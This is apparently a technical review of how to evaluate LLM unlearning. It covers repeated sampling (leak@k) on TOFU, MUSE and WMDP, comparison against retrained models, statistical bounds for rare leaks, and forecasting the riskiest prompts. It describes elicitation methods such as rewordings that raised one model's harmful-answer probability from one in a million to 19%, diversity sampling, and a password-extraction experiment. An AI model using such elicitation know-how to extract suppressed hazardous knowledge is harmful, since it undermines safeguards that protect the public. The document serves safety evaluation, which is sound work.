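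These are some of the TOFU results with temperature and top-p both at 1, scored by entailment:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.655 | 0.764 |
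| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

BLUR-NPO, which is unrelated to Hu and colleagues' BLUR benchmark, sets priorities between forgetting and retaining instead of adding the two losses. LoUK is another recent method. RULE, the team's own method, repeatedly samples the model's answers, adds the leaking answers to the forget set and trains the model again. RULE-GradDiff does this with gradient ascent and training on retained text.

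The model with the entropy penalty leaked more than plain NPO at every k. Making a model's answers less varied reduces leaks only if the answer it usually gives is wrong. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't mention the switch to greedy decoding, though, so they may have tested only half of Scholten and colleagues' remedy.

They report that the methods' ranking is nearly always the same across settings and values of k. But LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO at k = 1, and more often at k = 128. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains how this can happen. Suppose one model's leak probabilities on three prompts are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another's are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single try, the first model leaks 53% of the time on average and the second 13%. By about 20 tries, the second is more likely to have leaked, because the first still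 almost never leaks on the first prompt. LoUK may likewise have left a small chance of leaking on many questions.

On TOFU, top-p mattered more than temperature. With top-p at 0.2, leaks hardly increased with k even at T = 1, but with top-p at 1 they increased even at T = 0.2. This is probably because a top-p of 0.2 often leaves only one token to choose from, which makes it nearly the same as greedy decoding. The result doesn't mean that a high temperature is safe at the settings people normally use.

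RULE's remarkable scores on TOFU come from a test that favours it. RULE trains on the same questions that the test asks, and uses the same entailment score to pick the leaks it trains on and to grade the result. A low score could therefore mean only that, for these questions, the model has stopped producing answers that the entailment score flags. On MUSE, where RULE trained on separately written questions, the gain was much smaller. The word-overlap score rose from 0.15 at k = 1 to 0.68 at k = 128 for RULE with NPO, compared with 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, the model RULE had started from.

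### The model that never saw the forget set

The second row of the table is a baseline for interpreting the others. The retrained model was not trained on the forget set, so it has nothing to leak, yet its score rises from 0.169 to 0.622. An evaluator who took leak@128 at face value would conclude that this model reveals most of the facts about 20 authors who were not in its training data.

Some of the model's correct answers must be lucky guesses. It did learn about 180 other authors, whom GPT-4 invented to the same specifications, so it knows what kind of answer to expect. A question about an author's gender or genre has only a few plausible answers. Repeated sampling also gives the model many chances to guess. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in any one sample has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples.

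Lenient scoring has the same effect. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean answers and its mistakes are independent, it again has a 72% chance of flagging at least one of 128. Leak@k takes the highest score, so a single mistake can raise the result. The published results don't separate lucky guesses from judging errors, but the evaluator could tell them apart by reading the retrained model's flagged answers.

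A retrained model may also know a fact from somewhere else. On MUSE, one retrained model gave the correct number of job cuts at Vodafone, 11,000, in the most revealing of 128 answers. LUCID found that nearly a third of the facts in MUSE's news forget set also appear in the retain set, and this may be one of them. Another correct answer was the Polish bus route's new number, 669, which is fairly easy to guess because the question gives the old one, 666.

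The unlearned model's score therefore needs a comparison with the retrained model's score at the same k. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which tests whether forgetting in one language carries over to others, uses a simple formula for this:

residual access = (unlearned − retrained) ÷ (original − retrained)

It is 0 if the unlearned model scores the same as the retrained one and 100% if unlearning has changed nothing. Applying it to the TOFU scores gives:

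| Method | k = 1 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 77% | 81% |
| NPO | 31% | 47% |
| BLUR-NPO | −50% | −27% |
| RULE-GradDiff | −141% | −220% |

NPO's raw score rises by 0.54 between k = 1 and k = 128, but the retrained model's rises by 0.45, so most of NPO's increase could have occurred without any retained knowledge. NPO's residual access still grows from 31% to 47%, so sampling many answers reveals some knowledge that a single answer does not. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model at every k, so although its score of 0.552 is high, the average gives no evidence that it retains more knowledge of these authors than a model never trained on them.

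Individual questions can still give such evidence. One published example concerns the author Ji-Yeon Park, who writes about leadership. The most revealing of the retrained model's 128 answers was "psychology", while one of BLUR-NPO's was "leadership". In another example, NPO eventually produced the author's full name, Moshe Ben-David, which is very hard to guess, while the retrained model's closest answer was "Amos Golan". It is therefore better to compare the two models question by question, and then draw fresh answers to the questions where the unlearned model leaks more, because a few of the differences across 400 questions will be due to chance.

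A single retrained model is also an imperfect standard, because another training run would produce slightly different answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares several models retrained on TOFU with different random seeds. The retrained models assigned similar probabilities to one another's answers, while the unlearned models assigned those answers much lower probabilities. NPO tended to produce unrelated gibberish, and DPO tended to produce refusals. Neither behaved like a model that had never been trained on TOFU's fictitious authors, regardless of how many of its answers leaked information.

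RULE's negative figures show a related problem. A model never trained on text about Korvath would sometimes answer that the bell came from ship anchors. A model that names silver, cannons, coins and roofing but never anchors is suppressing the answer, and someone who noticed the gap could learn from it. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests for this kind of clue by measuring how well an outsider can tell from a model's answers which questions belonged to the forget set. The outsider should do no better than chance on a retrained model, and this held on TOFU at all three model sizes. *Compared to What?* (2026) calibrates unlearning tests on models built to hold, lack or merely suppress certain facts. It reports that over-suppression was the only signal that flagged every unlearned model.

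Reisizadeh and colleagues instead treat lower scores as better. They describe successful unlearning as a low score at k = 1 and slow growth as k increases, which they measure with a fitted rate. The rate is 0.155 for the retrained model, 0.141 for LoUK and 0.135 for BLUR-NPO, so by their criterion both methods do better than true forgetting. A developer might prefer a model that never guesses a hazardous fact, but she would then be measuring how well the model withholds the answer, which is little evidence of whether the knowledge is gone.

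### Choosing k

A larger k doesn't always make a better test. On TOFU, the gap between the original and retrained models grows from 0.119 at k = 1 to 0.283 at k = 32, then narrows to 0.264 at k = 128 as the retrained model gets more answers right by chance. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same effect in tests of reasoning and recommends values of k between 2 and 32 for them. With greedy decoding, the gap is already 0.26, because the original model leaks on 34.3% of questions and the retrained model on only 8.3%. Sampling is therefore useful mainly for finding leaks that greedy decoding misses, and much less for telling the two models apart on average.

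The right k also depends on what a user could do with the answers. Unlike the judge, someone who asks about the bell 128 times doesn't have the reference answer. If 120 answers mention church silver and one mentions ship anchors, the user has little reason to pick the anchors, unless they can check each answer or the correct one is unusually detailed and consistent. The evaluator should therefore report the single-answer rate next to leak@k.

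### WMDP, where there is no retrained model

On WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues tested only RMU and NPO. RMU's multiple-choice score rose with k, and top-p again mattered more than temperature. NPO's score stayed at about 26% for every k and setting.

RMU's rise is weak evidence of a leak, because leak@k on multiple-choice questions soon approaches 1 even for a model that knows nothing. A model that picked one of four letters at random would be right at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. NPO's line would also have risen if the model had been guessing at random. It stayed flat because the model kept making the same choice, which fits the team's explanation that aggressive unlearning had disrupted its ability to choose.

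They also removed the options and had a language model grade the written answers. RMU leaked almost nothing with temperature and top-p at 0.2, but its leakage clearly increased with k when both were 1. NPO scored 0 in every setting because it wrote gibberish. RMU's increase is better evidence against it than a multiple-choice result would be, since the model can't eliminate wrong options it isn't given. However, the judge gives a middle grade to answers with relevant knowledge that don't directly support the correct one. A model that retains only general biology could earn that grade, and is more likely to earn it at least once in 128 answers than in a single answer.

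The published WMDP results can show that more sampling raises RMU's score, but not how much of the rise comes from target knowledge rather than guessing, general knowledge or judging error. A retrained model would show this, but nobody has one for WMDP because of the cost of retraining.

There are two partial substitutes. An evaluator could sample 200 answers per question from O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data. These models differ from Zephyr in other ways, so they would give only a rough idea of how often a model without the knowledge answers correctly. The evaluator could also have the judge score the unlearned model's answers against a plausible false reference. If the false answer, "old cannons", gets nearly the same leak@128 as the true one, "ship anchors", the model is probably guessing. If "ship anchors" scores much higher, the model may well have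 retained the fact, although the true answer might also be easier to guess.

### Finding more leaks with fewer answers

Independent sampling is inefficient for finding rare answers because most of the samples repeat the common ones. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) compared it with sampling for variety. Sampling for variety produced harmful answers about as often as large-scale independent sampling while using 8% to 29% as much computation, and the failures it found were more distinct from one another. When only a small number of answers was allowed, its success rate was 26% to 40% higher than those of independent sampling and an older method for producing varied text.

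Hajra and colleagues tested models that had learned to refuse harmful requests, so the savings might differ for unlearned models. Answers chosen for variety also aren't independent draws, so the evaluator can't use them to calculate leak@k. She could use them to check whether the Korvath model ever mentions the anchors, then draw ordinary samples to estimate how often it does.

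## Estimating leaks from prompts too rare to appear in the test

Sampling more answers to the same prompts can't reveal a leak that only occurs with a prompt the evaluator never tried. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 prompts from her generator makes the Korvath model mention the ship anchors, and the other 999 never do. If she tests m independent prompts, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.999^m:

| Prompts tested | Chance of finding no leak |
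|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

A test with 100 questions, like MUSE's on news articles, would miss a leak this rare nine times in ten.

A tester usually doesn't know the leak rate and wants to estimate how high it could be after a test finds no leaks. If the rate is q, the chance that m prompts produce no leaks is (1 − q)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is very close to 3/m because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 1,000 prompts with no leaks, the tester can be 95% confident that the leak rate is at most 0.3%. If the test finds one leak, the bound rises to about 4.7/m. Both bounds assume that the judge catches every leak.

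A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 leaks in a million prompts. To bring the bound down to one in a million, she would need three million clean prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that even at one in a million, a model that answers a million queries a day would produce an average of one harmful answer daily. (The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.)

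The bound also works for sampled answers if the tester draws one answer per prompt. q is then the probability that a prompt elicits a leak, averaged over all prompts. A rate of 0.1% could therefore mean that the model always leaks on one prompt in 1,000, or that it leaks once in 1,000 tries on every prompt.

### Near-duplicate prompts

The 3/m bound requires independent prompts, but generators repeat themselves. Suppose the evaluator's 1,000 prompts form 100 clusters of 10, and the prompts in each cluster are rewordings of one question. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same cluster. It is 0 if they leak independently and 1 if they always leak together. For clusters of size c:

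effective sample size = m ÷ (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this gives 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182 independent prompts. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Each prompt has nine relatives, and each relative adds half the variance that the prompt would contribute alone. The variance of the measured leak rate is therefore 5.5 times what it would be with 1,000 independent prompts. If she uses 182 in place of 1,000, her bound after a clean test rises from 0.3% to 1.6%.

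The figure of 182 is cautious for calculating the chance of missing every leak, and the exact number depends on how the leaks cluster. Suppose one cluster in 500 is prone to leaks, and each prompt in such a cluster leaks half the time. The overall leak rate is still 1 in 1,000, and the correlation is about 0.5. There is an 82% chance that none of her 100 clusters is leak-prone, so she is about as likely to miss the problem as she would be with 200 independent prompts.

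She can't estimate ρ from a test that found no leaks. The safest approach is to count each cluster as one prompt, which gives her 100 prompts and a bound of 3%. She could also compare the elicitation probabilities within each cluster, which can differ even when no answer leaks.

Angell and colleagues found that such differences often span orders of magnitude. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, then estimated how often several models would answer each version. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. The 19% is the highest of 25 estimates, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. These models had also learned to refuse such questions, not unlearned the answers. Still, the result suggests that rewordings can help find rare leaks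 even if they barely change the average, as in Dahal and colleagues' benchmark.

### Sampling by harm category

A random sample may contain very few prompts from a small category of harm. Stratified sampling draws from each category separately, so the number from each isn't left to chance. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *TRACE* to build a test for programs that detect unsafe content. They divided unsafe prompts into 18 groups, by nine types of risk and two languages, and added a group of safe prompts in each language. They then drew 1% of the prompts in each of the 20 groups, for a total of 1,993.

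Drawing the same percentage of prompts from every group keeps the groups in proportion, but small groups then contribute very few prompts. At 1%, a group of 1,000 prompts contributes only ten. If none of the ten produces a leak, the leak rate for that group could still be as high as 26%.

The alternative is to test the same number from each category and correct for this afterwards. Suppose 95% of users' questions about Korvath concern its history and 5% concern its crafts, and the evaluator can afford 1,000 prompts:

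| | History | Crafts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True leak rate | 0.2% | 4% | 0.39% |
| Proportional sample | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Expected leaks | 1.9 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Equal sample | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Expected leaks | 1 | 20 | 21 |

The equal sample has a raw leak rate of 2.1%, which is more than five times too high because half of the prompts are about crafts. To correct it, she weights each category's rate by its share of users' questions:

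0.95 × (1 ÷ 500) + 0.05 × (20 ÷ 500) = 0.0039

In this example, both designs estimate the overall rate with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. But for crafts alone, the standard error is 2.8 points with the proportional sample and 0.9 with the equal one. The proportional sample also has a 13% chance of containing no crafts leak.

Equal samples can make the overall estimate less precise. If both categories leaked at the same rate, the 1,000 prompts would estimate the overall rate only as precisely as about 550 prompts sampled proportionally. The weights are also uncertain, since nobody knows how often people will ask about each hazardous subject, so the evaluator should report each category's rate as well as the weighted average. If no prompt produced a leak, the equal sample would give an upper bound of 0.6% for each category, while the proportional sample would give 0.3% for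 history and 6% for crafts.

An evaluator could also group prompts by how likely they are to leak. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) describes a predictor of which prompts will leak after unlearning, trained on 80% of a set of 28,800 prompts and tested on the rest. All variants of a prompt stayed on the same side of the split, so the predictor couldn't score well just by recognising rewordings. It is meant to help developers decide which facts need more resource-intensive unlearning, but an evaluator could use it to test more of the high-risk prompts and then reweight the results.

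### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

A test with no leaks contains more information than the 3/m bound uses. One prompt might leak in 1 of every 1,000 answers and another in 1 of every billion, but a single clean answer makes them look the same. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. Their method has five steps:

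1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m test prompts.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share of all possible prompts that would score at least as high as i ÷ (m + 1).
4. Plot the logarithm of this share against the score for the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the size of the larger set.

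The score is −2.22 for a probability of 0.01%, −1.53 for 1%, 0.37 for 50% and 2.25 for 90%. It has no upper limit, so extending the line can't produce a probability above 1.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values. If the original distribution meets some fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample tends to follow one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a high score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink as its training grows. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but experiments have to show whether it works.

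To derive the forecast, let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The fitted line is:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Then:

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the last formula for Q(n), but this doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) restates the method with a plus sign.

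Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 prompts on the Korvath model, and her line passes through an elicitation probability of 0.01% for one prompt in 100 and 0.1% for one in 1,000. Then a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.5, so Q(n) is about −1.36 and the forecast is 2.1%. The printed formula would give 97% for one prompt in 1,000, where the line passes through 0.1%.

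On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Here the factor is 3/4:

| One prompt in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The evaluator can also read the same line in the other direction to find the share of prompts whose probability of leaking is above a chosen value. She can combine the forecast tail with the probabilities she measured to estimate the chance of at least one leak if the model answers each of n prompts once. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to leak.

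### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 chemical and biological subjects. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. None of these models had undergone unlearning. The researchers compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

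The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is impressive for such a simple method, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,500. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the line's average error by 0.68, but reduced the log-normal forecast's by only 0.08.

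The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecast did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. A perfect value of Q(n) would underestimate about 63% of the time, since that is the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds a level that one in n exceeds on average. The line therefore leans further towards overestimates than it appears to against the 50% that Jones and colleagues expect from an unbiased method. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of this to the third step. The highest test scores are, on average, rarer than their assigned shares imply, which tilts the line and makes the forecast too high.

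Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact answer, which takes a single pass through the model. For Korvath, the evaluator could measure the probability of "Tamm made the bell from melted ship anchors", but this would miss every other way of revealing the fact. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those with a relevant keyword. Their predictions had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. They also correctly predicted when the highest probability would pass 50% in three of four cases. These results are more relevant to unlearning tests, but the cost of sampling limited the experiment to one model and a few subjects.

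### Measuring very small probabilities

If a prompt leaks once in 1,000 answers, 100 sampled answers will usually contain no leak. The estimated probability is then 0, which has no finite score, so the evaluator can't use the prompt to fit the line.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then weight each answer by the real model's probability of producing it divided by the copy's. Suppose the real Korvath model outputs "ship anchors" once in 10,000 answers and the altered copy outputs it half the time. Each leak from the copy gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If 250 of the copy's 500 answers are leaks, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's rate.

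Angell and colleagues created the altered copy by shifting the model's activations away from refusal. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it works badly if the copy rarely produces the kind of answer in which the real model leaks.

For unlearned models, a copy that refuses less may not help, because unlearning may have hidden the knowledge by some means other than refusal. The original model could be used instead, since it retains knowledge of the anchors, but it would rarely produce the garbled mentions that an unlearned model may give. Importance sampling would then give a few rare answers very large weights, and most estimates would be too low. Mixing in some answers from the unlearned model would limit the weights.

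Angell and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could predict the worst case among new prompts. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to the test and the other 70% to a simulated deployment, and the predictions were accurate. But each question had 25 rewordings, so nearly every question in the deployment set also appeared in the test in different words, and the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. A harder trial would keep all rewordings of a question in the same set, as *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* does, and predict the worst case in a much larger deployment set.

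### When the riskiest prompts are of a different kind

Extending the line makes sense only if the tail is straight and the test includes the riskiest kinds of prompt in deployment. Suppose 1 prompt in 5,000 asks for a walking tour of Korvath, and such prompts leak 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none. In that case, the evaluator would fit her line to the other prompts and might forecast a highest leak probability of 2.1% among 100,000 prompts, but about 20 of those prompts would ask for tours, each with a 90% chance of leaking.

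Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment to study this problem. They instructed a model to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were much better than the rest at getting the model to reveal it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one, and the forecast based on the test was too low.

They found the same bias with real prompts from conversations marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, though they chose that example because the error was large. Jones and colleagues'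 forecasts were more often too high, perhaps because a single set of instructions had produced all their prompts on a subject, whereas WildChat's prompts come from many people with different aims.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest prompts do follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. The method might help a developer who has to make many forecasts from small tests. But another round of training could change what an unlearned model leaks, and it also requires examples of the rare prompts.

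### Reaching the tail in stages

Evaluators can also search for riskier prompts while tracking how rare they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this in stages. They draw a set of prompts, keep a fixed share with the worst results, and generate new prompts by making small changes to those, accepting only changes that keep the result at least as bad. Then they repeat the process with the new set. If each round keeps 10% of the prompts, and 30% of the prompts leak after three rounds, the estimated leak rate is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003.

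This method gives a failure rate because each stage's share is known, whereas the search that Ko and colleagues used to find damage in unlearned models does not give one. But the rate applies only to the distribution the first prompts came from. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs by using a second language model to turn random numbers into tokens, and they found that changing this model changed the estimated risk considerably. They describe their results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often people would see a failure.

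They tested for excessively long and repetitive answers and could get an estimate from as few as 200 prompts. A leak test would need a result that changes gradually, such as the elicitation probability. If each prompt were scored only as "leak" or "no leak", an evaluator whose first set of prompts produced no leaks would have no way to choose which prompts to keep.

### Applying the forecasts to unlearned models

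No published study seems to have forecast the tail over new prompts for an unlearned model. The closest work is the growth rate that Reisizadeh and colleagues fit to leak@k. If L₁ is the score for one answer and γ is the fitted rate, the predicted score for k answers is:

L(k) = 1 − (1 − L₁) × k^(−γ)

For BLUR-NPO on TOFU, L₁ is 0.109 and γ is 0.135. The formula gives 0.54 for 128 answers, close to the measured 0.55, and predicts 0.65 for 1,000. But the extra answers are to the same 400 questions, so the formula can't predict what would happen with new questions.

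Forecasting across prompts may be harder for unlearned models than for the Claude models. Unlearning can affect some forms of question much less than others, so a prompt set with a few unusual forms could contain a small, separate group of high-risk prompts. Forecasts from a single fitted line fail in that case. Fitting a separate line for each form of question would be better, if there are enough prompts of each.

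The evaluator should make the same forecast for a retrained model, if one exists. If that forecast also reaches 2.1% at 100,000 prompts, guessing alone could explain the unlearned model's result.

TOFU would be a good benchmark for testing this. A generator could write 100,000 questions about the forgotten authors, and researchers could forecast the highest elicitation probability from 1,000 of them, then check the forecast against the rest. Sampling on TOFU is fast with a small model, so the compute should be manageable.

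### Prompts the generator would never write

A test can miss a leaking prompt because the evaluator drew too few prompts from her generator, or because the generator would never have produced that prompt. Forecasting helps only with the first problem. If one in 5,000 generated prompts is about a walking tour, she can expect to see one eventually, and she might learn of the risk earlier from a good forecast. But if the generator never produces prompts about the winter when the fishing fleet stayed in port, neither a forecast for a billion of its prompts nor the 3/m bound covers leaks from such prompts.

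Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same source, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum tried a mismatch in the password experiment, taking test prompts only from the mildest family and deployment prompts from the others, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions of scores can look almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. A generator that closely imitates typical user prompts could therefore give a very misleading forecast.

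Some prompts are missing from the test because the model generating them was trained to refuse certain requests. Angell and colleagues chose Grok-3 because it refused less often than comparable models. It still declined to reword four questions, all on biosecurity, so the rewording experiment excluded them.

If the evaluator adds a second generator, she must first sample prompts from each, and can then use forecasts to decide how to divide her budget between them. Jones and colleagues compared prompts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a larger number from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using forecasts, they correctly picked the generator that would produce the higher elicitation probability 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

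She can check whether the generator misses some kinds of prompt by asking people who haven't seen its output to write their own. Suppose they write 200. On the Korvath line, one prompt in 200 should have an elicitation probability above about 0.02%. If one of theirs reaches 30%, it very probably doesn't belong to the same tail, and she should find out what kind of prompt it is and test more like it.
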